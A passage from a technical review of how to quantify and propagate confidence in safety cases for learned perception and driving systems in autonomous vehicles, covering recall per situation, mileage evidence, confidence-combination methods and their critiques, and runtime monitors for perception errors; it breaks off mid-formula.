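|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
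| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled recall treats all 24,650 people as trials with the same probability of detection. Its uncertainty is tiny because the total is large, but only 22 of those people were in fog at dawn or dusk. If the detector had missed all 22, the pooled recall would have fallen from 0.6532 to 0.6530.

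The marginal opinion has the same expected recall, 0.653, but about 21 times as much uncertainty (0.00174 instead of 0.000081). For bicycles, cars and trucks, the ratio is between 15 and 25. The increase reflects the lack of data in rare situations and doubt about how often each situation occurs. The uncertainty is still small, equivalent to that of a test with about 1,150 people, so a reviewer who saw only the marginal opinion would have no reason to suspect that the detector finds just one person in four in fog at dawn. The separate opinions are the valuable part of the method because they show this weakness.

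The detector appears to be weak in fog at dawn or dusk, although the paper lists this among the situations where recall appears adequate but uncertainty is high. It found 5 people and missed 17, and the corresponding Beta distribution gives a probability of only about 0.5% that recall is above one half. Engineers therefore have reason to restrict the detector's use in these conditions as well as to collect more data. However, the 22 people may not be independent trials. If most of the 17 missed people stood in one distant crowd, the evidence would be much weaker.

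A truck on a foggy night is an even rarer case. The test data contained only one, and the detector missed it, so ordinary recall is 0%. *CUBICS* gives an expected value of 0.333 and an uncertainty of 0.667. The expected value is no better supported than the recall, since it comes entirely from the assumed base rate of 0.5. The high uncertainty is more useful because it shows that this situation needs more tests.

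Dividing driving conditions into finer situations soon leaves too little data for each one. The number of situations is the product of the number of values for each condition, so ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 situations, and ten conditions with four values each give more than a million. To show a failure probability below 0.0001 separately in each of 1,024 situations, developers would need about 31 million independent trials in total without a failure. *CUBICS* suggests models that share information between related situations. These would need less data, but the safety case would have to justify the assumption that the situations are related.

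Coarse divisions can hide failures that cluster inside a situation. The paper's example is people in dark clothing at night. Within "clear, night", the method treats every person as equally likely to be missed, so it could average a good result for pale coats with a bad one for dark coats. It also gives every miss the same weight, although missing a nearby, fully visible pedestrian is much more serious than missing a distant one behind a parked car. The published results do not separate people by distance, so a recall of 0.65 in clear daylight does not show whether a car with this detector would fail to brake for about a third of pedestrians.

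### Evidence from miles on the road

Counting harm on the road avoids having to decide which misses matter. Zhao and colleagues treat each mile as a trial with the same small probability of a fatality. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Under the formula for tests without a failure, autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is no higher than this. A widely cited RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock gives the same figure.

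This calculation leaves out everything the developers knew before the car went on the road. A Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete probability distribution over all possible failure rates, which few people can justify. Those who can't may choose a distribution for convenience, and its shape can largely determine the result when the data contain few or no failures.

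*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less. The assessor states only a partial belief, for example 90% confidence that the fatality rate is no higher than some ambitious engineering goal. Many distributions fit this statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. Let θ be the prior confidence that the rate is at or below the goal ε, and let *p* be the limit the developers want to claim. If there are no fatalities, the worst case puts all the favourable belief exactly at ε and the rest just above *p*. After *n* miles, the confidence that the rate is at most *p* is:

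C = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

For very small rates, solving this for *n* gives approximately:

n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set a goal of one hundredth of the human fatality rate and test the claim that the vehicle's rate is no higher than the human rate. To reach 95% confidence in the claim, an assessor needs 69 million fatality-free miles if they start out 90% confident that the vehicle meets the goal, and 476 million if they start out 10% confident. The classical calculation requires 275 million.

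The saving of about 200 million miles comes from the prior belief. An assessor who was already 95% confident that the car met the goal would need no miles at all, so the evidence for the prior matters as much as the driving. The paper suggests that some of this evidence could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which do not use machine learning and which engineers can verify by conventional means. But it leaves open how anyone could justify a belief strong enough for the safety levels that developers want. The method also cannot support a claim that the rate is below ε, however far the car drives, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates that low.

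A fatality greatly increases the mileage needed to support a safety claim. To claim a limit of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles after one fatality, an assessor using the conservative method with 90% prior confidence needs 3.88 billion miles. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts with every failure rate equally likely requires 1.15 billion. The conservative method requires more because the assessor's stated belief allows for a car so safe that a fatality would be almost impossible. In the worst case, all the assessor's confidence rests on the car being that safe, and one fatality is strong evidence that it isn't.

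All these figures assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but developers update their software regularly. Suppose a car has completed the 69 million miles and the company releases a new version. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, all the old miles count. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The 170 million is more than the old version needed from the start, because the assessor has a direct belief about the safety of the old version but only a comparison for the new one. A modest doubt about whether a retrained network is as safe as the old one can therefore cancel most of the value of the old one's record. Zhao and colleagues apply the same calculation to a car that moves to another city.

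Companies also record *disengagements*, when a safety driver takes over or the system hands back control. Zhao and colleagues argue against using these to measure safety, even though they happen much more often than crashes. Drivers sometimes intervene when there is no danger, and sometimes neither the driver nor the car detects a danger and only luck prevents a crash. As the system improves, drivers may also trust it more and become slower to intervene. A long decline in disengagements also does not show that the latest update is safe, because an update can make the car worse, and this becomes visible only after more failures.

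The mileage model treats every mile as an independent trial, although a snowstorm can make a hundred consecutive miles dangerous. Zhao and colleagues consider the model an acceptable approximation in many cases and leave correlated failures for future work. The strength of mileage evidence also depends on the operational profile, meaning the conditions in which the miles were driven. For example, 69 million miles on dry motorways would be weak evidence about safety in a wet city at night.

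### When one network drives end to end

Some driving systems replace the separate detector and planner with one network that turns camera images into a planned path or into steering and pedal commands. Such an *end-to-end* network may never output pedestrian detections, so testers may have no recall to measure. Some designs do produce detections as an intermediate output, which testers can check, but accurate detections do not establish that the planned path takes the detected people into account.

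One option is to define failure as a difference between the network's path and the human driver's path in the same recording. This is a poor definition, because several paths may be safe and a small difference from the human's path may be enough to hit a cyclist. A recording also can't show the effects of the network's decisions. On the road, each steering movement changes the next camera images, so small errors can build up into situations that no human driver recorded.

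A trial of an end-to-end network is therefore best defined as a complete encounter or drive, in a simulator or on a road, in which the network controls the car. Testers can record collisions, the smallest distance to a pedestrian, or whether the car stopped at a stop sign. These outcomes reflect safety much more directly than a miss in one image, but developers can't collect them as easily as results from large image sets. For a failure probability of 0.0001, they would need 30,000 independent encounters, and that many again for each situation they want to make a separate claim about.

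*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that most public evidence about end-to-end driving systems still consists of benchmark results, and that formal verification of large driving networks is much less developed. The survey distinguishes good benchmark results from safety in operation and predicts that practical systems will need runtime mechanisms to constrain or monitor the learned planner. Researchers have begun to develop safety-case patterns for networks that combine vision, language and driving actions, as in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026). A pattern can organise the argument, but developers still have to measure how often the system mishandles encounters in each situation and how often a separate safeguard then prevents harm.

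An emergency brake that works independently of the end-to-end network is one such safeguard, and engineers can test it separately. However, its success rate depends on the dangers it has to handle. Zhao and colleagues point out that these come from the learned system's failures and change as that system evolves. If a retrained network starts to approach crossings faster, the same brake will prevent fewer collisions, even though its old test results are still correct.

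## How doubt about a component carries up the argument

A test result usually supports a claim near the bottom of a safety case, but the decision to let a car drive depends on the claim at the top. To estimate how much doubt about a detector lowers confidence in the top claim, engineers can express their confidence in each claim as the probability that it is true, then combine the probabilities.

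For example, the top claim for an emergency brake might be that the car brakes in time for people in its path, as often as its safety target requires. This claim depends on all four claims below, which use invented figures.

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 7% of people within 50 metres | 0.95 |
| The software turns a detection into a brake request in time | 0.99 |
| The brakes slow the car as required | 0.99 |
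| The car drives only in conditions its developers tested | 0.98 |

If the claims are independent, learning that one is false would not change anyone's confidence in the others, and the figures multiply:

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.912

The 91.2% figure is the confidence that all four claims are true. It is not the share of encounters in which the car brakes in time, since the first claim allows for some misses.

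Independence between the claims is doubtful, because fog could both take the car outside its tested conditions and hide people from the detector. However the claims depend on each other, the Fréchet bounds limit the confidence that all four are true. The doubts are 0.05, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, which add up to 0.09, so this confidence is at least 0.91. It equals 0.91 only if no two claims can be false together. It is at most 0.95, the confidence in the weakest claim.

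If confidence in the detector falls to 0.70, the product drops to 0.672, and the bounds are 0.66 and 0.70. Dependence makes little difference, and even perfect brakes and software could not raise the result above 0.70. *Assurance 2.0* describes confidence as a "weakest link" phenomenon for this reason.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, show that multiplying the confidence in each claim can give an exact result even when the claims are not independent. Each figure must then be the confidence in a claim given that the earlier claims are true, for example that the software responds in time given that the detector works as required. But they no longer recommend this method for general use, because the product shrinks as the argument grows. With 100 independent claims at 0.99 each, the top-level confidence would be only 0.37, and without assuming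 independence, the guaranteed minimum would be zero.

### Doubt about the evidence and doubt about the step

Confidence in a detector can be 0.70 even when nobody disputes its test results. Bloomfield and Rushby split the use of evidence into two claims. The *measured claim* states what the test found, such as that the detector reported 2,334 of 2,440 simulated cones. The *useful claim* states what this means for safety, such as that the detector misses at most 7% of cones on the road. The step from the first claim to the second depends on conditions, for example that simulated cones look enough like real ones. Bloomfield and Rushby record these conditions in a *sideclaim*, which needs its own support.

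In a GSN diagram, engineers can mark the link between evidence and goal with an *assurance claim point* and attach a separate argument for trusting that link. Herd and colleagues list this as one way to justify a step, along with writing a justification or looking for reasons to doubt the step. The mark shows that a reviewer can accept the test report and still reject the conclusion.

Both kinds of doubt enter one formula. If *E* is the premise and *C* the conclusion:

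P(C) = P(E) × P(C if E is true) + (1 − P(E)) × P(C if E is false)

Suppose the engineers are 0.99 confident that the test result is correct. They are 0.70 confident that the detector meets its limit on the road if the result is correct, and 0.10 confident if it is wrong. Their overall confidence that the detector meets its limit is 0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.694. Checking the labels again could raise this to 0.70 at most. To raise it further, they would have to strengthen the step from the test result to performance on the road, for instance by comparing the simulator with labelled images from real roads.

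The formula also limits how much a machine-learning metric can contribute to a safety claim. When the premise goes from certainly false to certainly true, confidence in the claim changes by at most the difference between the two conditional figures, here 0.60. High recall on single images would make a much smaller difference to a claim about braking in time. Herd and Heinemann add uncertainty by hand to their cone detector's opinion, which lowers confidence but doesn't show which doubt about the step the added uncertainty represents.

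Analysts often leave out of the calculation how confident they would be in the conclusion if the premise were false. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in the lower claim, the sideclaim and the inference, for example 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684. In effect, this assigns zero confidence to the conclusion if any of the three fails. The product is therefore a minimum, since a detector may be good enough even if the argument for it is bad.

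### A second braking path

Redundancy can compensate for a weak component. Suppose the developers add a backup detector that can trigger the brakes on its own, and confidence that it suffices alone is 0.90, while confidence in the original detector is still 0.70. If the two claims are independent, the doubts multiply to 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03, so confidence that at least one detector is adequate is 0.97. Replacing the original detector's 0.70 with 0.97 raises the product for the top claim from 0.672 to 0.932, slightly more than it was before the detector came into doubt.

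If both detectors use the same camera, the guaranteed confidence in the pair is only 0.90. In the worst case, whatever makes the backup inadequate also makes the original detector inadequate, so having both is no better than having the backup alone. The guaranteed confidence in the top claim is then 0.86.

Shared weaknesses thus have opposite effects in the two calculations. When all claims must hold, the overall doubt is lower if they fail together, and assuming independence gives a figure close to the worst case. When one of two claims is enough, shared weaknesses increase the doubt because they can make both claims fail. Assuming independence then understates the doubt, by a larger factor when the claims are stronger. Two independent paths, each with 0.999 confidence, leave a doubt of one in a million, but without independence the doubt could be one in a thousand.

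Separate cameras would not fully solve the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, observe that it is hard to build a safeguard for a self-driving car that does not depend on machine learning to perceive other road users. Two networks with different cameras may still both fail to recognise people in dark coats because neither had enough such people in its training data.

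### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* models the cause of dependence instead of relying on a general assumption about it. Each node stands for something uncertain, and arrows show which nodes directly influence which. The analyst assigns probabilities to the nodes without incoming arrows. For each of the other nodes, the analyst fills in a table with one probability for every combination of values of the nodes that influence it.

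For the two detectors, the network needs a node for the assumption that the shared camera provides usable images throughout the ODD. Let confidence in this be 0.92, and let neither detector be adequate if it is false. For the overall figures to remain 0.70 and 0.90, the detectors must be at about 0.761 and 0.978 when the assumption is true. If nothing else connects them, confidence that at least one is adequate is:

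0.92 × (1 − 0.239 × 0.022) = 0.915

Almost all of the remaining doubt comes from the camera. If engineers could confirm that its images are always usable, the figure would rise to 0.995. They can also use the network to infer causes from effects. If they found that the backup was inadequate, a bad camera would be the most likely explanation, so confidence in the original detector would fall from 0.70 to 0.15.

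Bloomfield and Rushby use a network to examine what passing a test means. Its nodes are the specification, the system, the test result and the *test oracle*, which decides whether each output is correct. For a detector, the image labels serve as the oracle. In their example, a correct system has a 98.5% chance of passing, but an incorrect one has a 33.1% chance, largely because the oracle is unreliable. A pass therefore only triples the odds that the system is correct. If the developers first require a specification that is suited to good tests, the chance that an incorrect system passes drops to 13.3%.

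Bloomfield and Rushby say that they "plucked from the air" the numbers in this example and consider the relationships more important. But the relationships are also a matter of judgement. Leaving out an arrow means claiming independence, and a safety case does not normally show that two of its branches depend on the same camera. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore reject automatic conversion of a safety argument into a network, since the network would leave out any dependency that the argument leaves out.

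The table for a claim with four yes-or-no premises needs 16 probabilities, and the table for one with ten needs 1,024. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* mentions *noisy-AND* and *noisy-OR* functions, which model premises that support a conclusion without settling it. These need roughly one number per premise but assume the premises act on the conclusion separately. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) found a more basic weakness in earlier proposals, which often gave no justification for their propagation formulas.

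A simpler Bayesian calculation links a faulty perception unit to an unsafe car. In *Safe AI* (2022), Rueß and Burton call the unit faulty if it fails to meet its specification. If a faulty unit is the only possible cause of failure, then:

P(failure) = P(failure if perception is faulty) × P(perception is faulty)

If the doubt about the detector is 0.30 and a faulty detector has a one-in-five chance of leading to failure, the probability of failure is 0.06. This is far less than the doubt about the component, but it assumes that the planner, brakes and everything else are perfect. The one-in-five figure is also hard to obtain, and Rueß and Burton suggest estimating it with worst-case distributions.

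### Dempster–Shafer belief functions

Probability divides all confidence between a claim and its negation. *Dempster–Shafer theory* allows an analyst to leave some confidence uncommitted. Bloomfield and Rushby explain it with the example of a noisy sensor pointed at a traffic signal. The analyst can assign *belief mass* to red, yellow and green individually, but also to "red or yellow" and to "any of the three". *Belief* in red counts only the mass on red. Its *plausibility* is one minus the belief that the signal is yellow or green, so it includes all the mass compatible with red.

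An analyst might assign 0.70 to the detector claim being true, 0.05 to its being false and 0.25 to "true or false". The belief is then 0.70, and the plausibility, which includes the uncommitted 0.25, is 0.95. If all the doubt about the other three claims in the braking example is also uncommitted, each of them has a plausibility of 1. If the evidence for the four claims is independent, the beliefs multiply and so do the plausibilities, which gives the top claim a belief of 0.672 and a plausibility of 0.95. The gap between these two values represents missing evidence, whereas the Fréchet range of 0.66 to 0.70 represents unknown dependence between claims whose confidence is already settled.

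When several sources give evidence about the same claim, the analyst has to combine their masses. *Dempster's rule* does this by multiplying them, discarding the part where the sources contradict each other and scaling up the rest. It assumes that the sources are independent, and it can give strange results when they conflict. For example, suppose one report puts 0.9 on the detector being adequate, another puts 0.9 on its being inadequate, and each leaves 0.1 uncommitted. The rule gives about 0.47 to each answer and leaves about 0.05 uncommitted. The uncommitted mass has fallen by about half, even though the reports disagree and a sensible engineer would want to find out which one is wrong.

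Other rules treat conflict differently, so an analyst has to choose a rule as well as supply the masses. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the theory plausible for weighing evidence but poorly suited to the logical steps higher up in an argument. Their objection is strongest if reviewers have already checked the logic separately, as Bloomfield and Rushby require. If the argument still has gaps, the uncommitted mass at least keeps a lack of evidence separate from evidence of failure.

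### Subjective logic

Subjective logic applies a similar idea to the opinions from the earlier section, with their belief, disbelief, uncertainty and base rate. Herd and colleagues give an opinion to every goal, assumption and item of evidence, and assign a mathematical operator to each link in the diagram. The main operators do the following:

| Operator | Use | Input from the analyst |
|---|---|---|
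| Conjunction | All of several claims must hold | An opinion on each claim |
| Deduction | A premise supports a conclusion | Opinions on the conclusion if the premise is true and if it is false |
| Fusion | Several sources address one claim | An opinion from each source and a judgement of their independence |
| Discounting | A source may be untrustworthy | An opinion on the source |

For two independent claims, conjunction is:

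b = b₁b₂ + [(1 − a₁)a₂b₁u₂ + a₁(1 − a₂)u₁b₂] / (1 − a₁a₂)

d = d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂

u = 1 − b − d

a = a₁a₂

The expected values multiply, so opinions with expected values of 0.70, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98 again give 0.672. But the belief figure can be misleading. If an untested detector, whose opinion is (0, 0, 1), is combined with a claim that is certainly true, (1, 0, 0), and both have the usual base rate of 0.5, the pair still receives a belief of one third. The expected value correctly remains 0.5 because the new base rate is 0.25. The spurious belief disappears if the certain claim has a base rate of 1. A routine choice of base rate could therefore mislead a reviewer who reads belief as support from evidence.

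Deduction applies the earlier formula for a premise and a conclusion to opinions instead of probabilities. Herd and colleagues also use it for assumptions. They can leave a goal conditional, as in "the car brakes in time, if the camera is clean", or combine it with the opinion about the camera to get an unconditional goal. After combining them, they mark the assumption as used, because applying it again higher in the argument could count the same doubt twice. If two required claims are certain apart from a shared assumption at 0.90, confidence that both hold is 0.90. Applying the assumption to each claim and then multiplying would give 0.81.

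For fusion, the analyst needs to know whether sources rely on separate information. Suppose two analysts each report that a detector found all 20 objects in a test. If they ran separate tests, *cumulative fusion* adds the counts, and uncertainty falls from 0.091 to 0.048. If they read the same test log, *averaging fusion* correctly leaves it at 0.091. Herd and colleagues call this separateness of information *evidential independence* and distinguish it from statistical independence between events.

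Discounting multiplies a source's belief and disbelief by the trust in that source and turns the rest into uncertainty. The earlier adjustment for simulated cones, which moved a fifth of the belief and disbelief into uncertainty, was discounting with a trust of 0.8. If trust falls to zero, the opinion is entirely uncertain, which is sensible because a worthless test report gives no reason to think the detector is bad.

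Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish *undercutting defeaters*, which give a reason to doubt a claim, from *rebutting defeaters*, which give a reason to believe its opposite. For example, finding that many test labels are wrong would undercut the claim about the detector, while recordings in which the detector misses one pedestrian in five would rebut it. Discounting suits the faulty labels. Herd and Heinemann handle counter-evidence with a *refuting challenger*, an operator that moves belief into disbelief and leaves uncertainty unchanged. If it moved half of the belief in the cone detector, the expected value would fall to about 0.48, compared with 0.73 after discounting by half. They apply the operator during driving when a monitor reports a violation.

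### Implausible results

Graydon and Holloway tested whether such calculations can support a decision to put a critical system into service. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016) reviews twelve techniques based on Bayesian networks, Dempster–Shafer theory, Jøsang's opinion triangle (the form of opinion used in subjective logic), related methods and weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway changed some of the inputs in the proposers' own worked examples and, for nine of the twelve techniques, found a case with an implausible result. They had no example they could reproduce or adapt for the other three.

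One counterexample to a Dempster–Shafer technique uses a system with 21 hazards. When the evidence that the developers have dealt with one of the hazards is rated 0.80 sufficient, the top claim scores 0.801. Graydon and Holloway changed that rating to 0.05 sufficient and 0.90 insufficient, and the top claim fell only to 0.765, which is still acceptable under the technique. If that hazard were a failure to detect pedestrians, the car would still have had an acceptable score despite strong evidence against its pedestrian detector.

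They next merged 19 of the other hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it. Sufficiency for the top claim fell to 0.079, and the technique now rejected the argument. Whether a car is fit for the road should not depend on whether "pedestrian ahead" and "cyclist ahead" are listed as one hazard or two.

Another counterexample involves a Bayesian network pattern in which confidence that a system is safe depends partly on whether its list of hazards is complete. With 85% confidence that the list is complete, the network gives 89.5% confidence in safety. With 0.1%, it still gives 86.4%. The published results lie on a straight line, and extending it to zero shows that the network's tables in effect assign 86.4% confidence to safety even if the list is certainly incomplete.

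Bloomfield and Rushby answer that their method multiplies the confidence in the other claims, here 90%, by the confidence in the list. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) mention, but advise against, a different formula that falls back to 50% when the justification for a step fails. The table compares the three.

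| Confidence in the hazard list | Network pattern | Product | Fallback to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% | 84.0% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.1% | 50.0% |

All three are versions of the formula for a premise and a conclusion. They differ only in the confidence they assign to safety when the list is incomplete, which is 86.4%, zero or 50%. The choice hardly matters while the list is trustworthy, so the strong-evidence examples that proposers tend to publish will not reveal a bad choice. It matters a great deal once a premise comes into doubt, which is the situation a safety case that updates during driving is meant to handle. The product is the safest of the three for deciding whether to keep driving, provided nobody reads 0.1% as near-certainty that the car is unsafe.

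### How far the replies go

Bloomfield and Rushby's main reply to the 21-hazard example is that nobody should calculate confidence until reviewers have found the argument logically sound. A claim supported at 0.05 would fail that review, so nobody would do the calculation. This is a good answer for a safety case that people review, but it is less helpful for one that a car updates every few seconds, because a claim that passed review at 0.95 can later fall to 0.05 with no reviewer present. The car would need a minimum confidence for each important claim as well as for the top-level claim.

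Their method can also hide a weak claim. When lower claims cover separate hazards or conditions, Bloomfield and Rushby average the confidences in them, weighted by each claim's share of the total risk. In their example, the confidences are 90%, 95% and 80%, the weights are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the average is 90.5%. This is the probability that the argument covers the next hazard a car meets. But a car will meet all of the hazards over its lifetime, so all three claims need to be true. The probability of that is 68.4% if the claims are independent, and it could be as low as 65% if they are not.

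Sideclaims can also make additional favourable evidence lower the calculated confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby consider software with 95% confidence from testing and 90% from static analysis, which examines the code without running it. If the two methods are independent, they give 99.5% together. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90% confidence in the methods' independence and adequacy and get 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. If the only doubt is about independence, a better calculation keeps the 95% as the fallback: 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99.1%.

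Others have looked for better formulas since the critique, and Hafver and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2019) as one example. But Graydon and Holloway do not claim that the underlying mathematics is wrong, and a formula that passes their examples would not fully answer them. They ask for evidence that typical analysts get trustworthy results. They want different analysts to reach similar figures for the same argument, equivalent arguments to receive similar figures, and systems given higher confidence figures to have fewer accidents later.

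The evidence Graydon and Holloway found was thin. For one Dempster–Shafer technique, Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge the strength of argument steps on a five-point scale. The technique's results differed from the students' judgements by 0.66 to 1.10 points, depending on the type of step. When the students judged the same step twice, their own answers differed by 0.62 to 1.03 points. Graydon and Holloway call this encouraging. However, Cyra and Górski had used the students' answers to set the technique's parameters, and agreement between the technique and the students does not show that either judges safety correctly. In a survey on another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments of evidence more accurate, but the survey did not measure accuracy.

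Practical problems remain even with a sound formula. Nobody has a reliable source for figures such as the 0.70 for the step from simulator to road. One technique requires nine probabilities and a table for every reasoning step, and a full safety case might contain thousands of steps. Most proposals also don't explain what to decide when confidence is, say, 80%. Rueß and Burton accept the criticism and see no plausible justification for relying on these techniques in safety engineering without strong evidence that their results can be trusted.

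Despite the critique, engineers can still vary the inputs for a more modest purpose, to find out which doubt matters most. With the shared camera, the ranking would be the same over a wide range of figures. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* likewise reports advice to treat absolute values with caution and to use probabilistic assessment mainly for less critical systems, which would not normally include a driverless car's emergency brake.

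### Judging an argument by its open doubts

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, makes numerical confidence secondary. Reviewers first ask whether the argument makes logical sense and whether anyone has found a defeater that could overturn it. Developers must either refute each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt and show that the risk is negligible. They aim for *indefeasible* justification, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. They calculate confidence only after that, mainly to compare designs or decide where more evidence would be worth gathering.

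In the braking example, a reviewer might object that the detector's test images contained too few people in dark clothing. A probability of 0.95 for the detector could include this doubt without anyone mentioning it. Under Assurance 2.0, the developers have to test the detector on such people, restrict where the car drives, or explain why the remaining risk is negligible. They also have to consider how many small doubts they have accepted. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten minor warnings from a code checker may be tolerable when 100 are not.

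This standard is very hard for a black box to meet. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to trust the learned component as little as possible and to surround it with simpler safeguards. For a pedestrian detector, some serious defeaters will probably stay open, and the safety case then depends on safeguards that may themselves need learned perception. Reviewers also cannot be sure that they have thought of every defeater. Rueß and Burton recommend a systematic search, including attempts to build a complete argument that the system is unsafe.

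Hafver and colleagues replace the numbers with three values, so each claim is true, false or uncertain. A claim counts as true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, which requires enough representative evidence pointing in one direction, an uncontroversial interpretation, a trusted source and a sound method. Hafver and colleagues combine the values using ordinary logic and add a rule for the justification of a step. The conclusion takes the value of the argument below it if the justification is true, and is uncertain otherwise.

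They demonstrate this on a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs. Its developers want to show that it is as good as an expert inspecting the structure in person. In the example, the tool matches experts who look at the same photographs, and the knowledge behind this result is strong. But experts might find more cracks on site than in photographs. This defeater is unresolved, so the claim that the tool is as good as a physical inspection is uncertain. A pedestrian detector faces the same problem when it misses a dim figure that the people who label its test images also miss.

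Under this method, the emergency brake's top claim is uncertain whenever the claim about the detector is uncertain, however good the brakes are. A backup detector known to be sufficient on its own would restore confidence in the top claim. But if both detectors depend on the same camera and its images may be unusable, the claims about both are uncertain, and so is the top claim. A strong claim cannot mask a weak one, and splitting a hazard in two does not change the result if the evidence for both parts is equally strong.

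A drawback is that the method cannot rank doubts. Hafver and colleagues defend this by arguing that nobody should accept an argument with any uncertainty left in it, so all uncertainty needs attention. They have not yet tested the method on real cases, and a car on the road would need more than three values to tell a slight loss of confidence from a severe one. Someone also still has to decide when knowledge is strong enough, which reintroduces a threshold, stated in words instead of numbers.

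When knowledge is weak, Hafver and colleagues allow developers to assume a claim is true if they can reliably enforce it, or detect when it stops being true and respond. The claim that the car drives only in tested conditions could qualify because a monitor is supposed to detect fog or darkness in time. The top claim would then depend on that monitor as much as on the detector.

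## How a vehicle detects that its perception may be wrong

A car on the road has no ground truth, such as a reliable list of nearby pedestrians, to check its detector against. A *runtime monitor* is a function that watches the system or its surroundings during operation and signals possible problems. It therefore has to infer errors from what the car can measure, such as a disagreement between networks, an image unlike the training data, or a pedestrian who disappears from one frame to the next.

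These signs can be absent when the detector is wrong, so a monitor can miss errors. They can also appear when the detector is right, which can cause false alarms. Moving the monitor's alarm threshold to reduce one kind of mistake increases the other.

### Uncertainty inside the network

The simplest sign that perception may be wrong is a low confidence score, but a pedestrian the detector missed has no score, and the scores of other objects can be misleading. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested a warning for missed objects on a detector that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. If the highest score in a frame was low, the detector was assumed to have missed something ahead. This did worse than guessing, probably because frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, which makes it more likely that at least one scores high.

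Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training. In *dropout sampling*, engineers leave dropout on while the car drives, and the network runs several times on each image. The spread of its answers serves as a measure of uncertainty. An *ensemble* consists of several networks trained from different random starting points, and their disagreement serves as the measure. Both methods miss errors that all the versions share, such as a failure to recognise people in dark coats.

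Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, compared such methods on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Each monitor had to predict whether a planned path would come within a metre of another road user in the next three seconds. They measured how often a monitor rated a randomly chosen bad plan riskier than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. For the planner UniAD, dropout sampling scored 64% and an ensemble 82%. For a second planner, the ensemble scored only 70%.

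These were limited versions of both methods. Dropout acted on one small part of the planner, and the ensemble members all shared the modules from the first stage of training, so differences between their outputs could not reveal errors that arose in those modules. The spread of planned paths is also a poor measure of collision risk in principle, because a planner may produce different paths that are all safe, or the same dangerous path every time.

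Developers can also train a second network, a monitor, to recognise the detector's failures. They run the detector on labelled data, mark each frame in which it missed an object, and train the monitor to predict these marks from the detector's internal signals. Yatbaz and colleagues summarise each internal channel with five statistics, including its average and maximum, and feed the monitor a short sequence of frames. The monitor needs no labels on the road, but it needs access to the detector's internals, which a supplier may not provide. It can also miss failures unlike those in its training data, and an alarm does not show where the missed object is.

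Xiong and colleagues trained a monitor of this type on the planner's internal signals and on the predicted paths of other road users. It scored about 90% on all four planners they tested.

### Conformal methods

*Conformal prediction* attaches a statistical guarantee to a network's output without examining the network. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car in front. Developers test it on images held back for calibration and find that 95% of its estimates are within three metres of the true distance. On the road, an estimate of 40 metres becomes a range of 37 to 43 metres. About 95% of such ranges will contain the true distance if the new images are *exchangeable* with the calibration images, meaning that they could equally well have come from the same set.

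The guarantee is an average. If a tenth of the images show fog, the ranges could be right 99% of the time in clear weather and only 59% in fog, and still be right 95% of the time overall.

The same idea can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a method with four steps:

1. Train a network called an autoencoder to compress the training images and reconstruct them.
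2. Record the reconstruction error for each calibration image.
3. While driving, reconstruct the current image and find the share of calibration images with an error at least as large. This share is the *p-value*.
4. Combine the p-values and raise an alarm if too many are small.

If 20 of 1,000 calibration images have an error at least as large as the current image's, the p-value is 0.02. If the current image is exchangeable with the calibration images, a p-value of 0.02 or lower occurs about 2% of the time. Developers can therefore choose how often an ordinary image will count as unusual, but the method does not guarantee how many detector errors it will catch.

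To combine *N* p-values, Koutsoukos uses a quantity called a martingale:

M = ∫₀¹ (ε p₁^(ε−1)) × (ε p₂^(ε−1)) × … × (ε p_N^(ε−1)) dε

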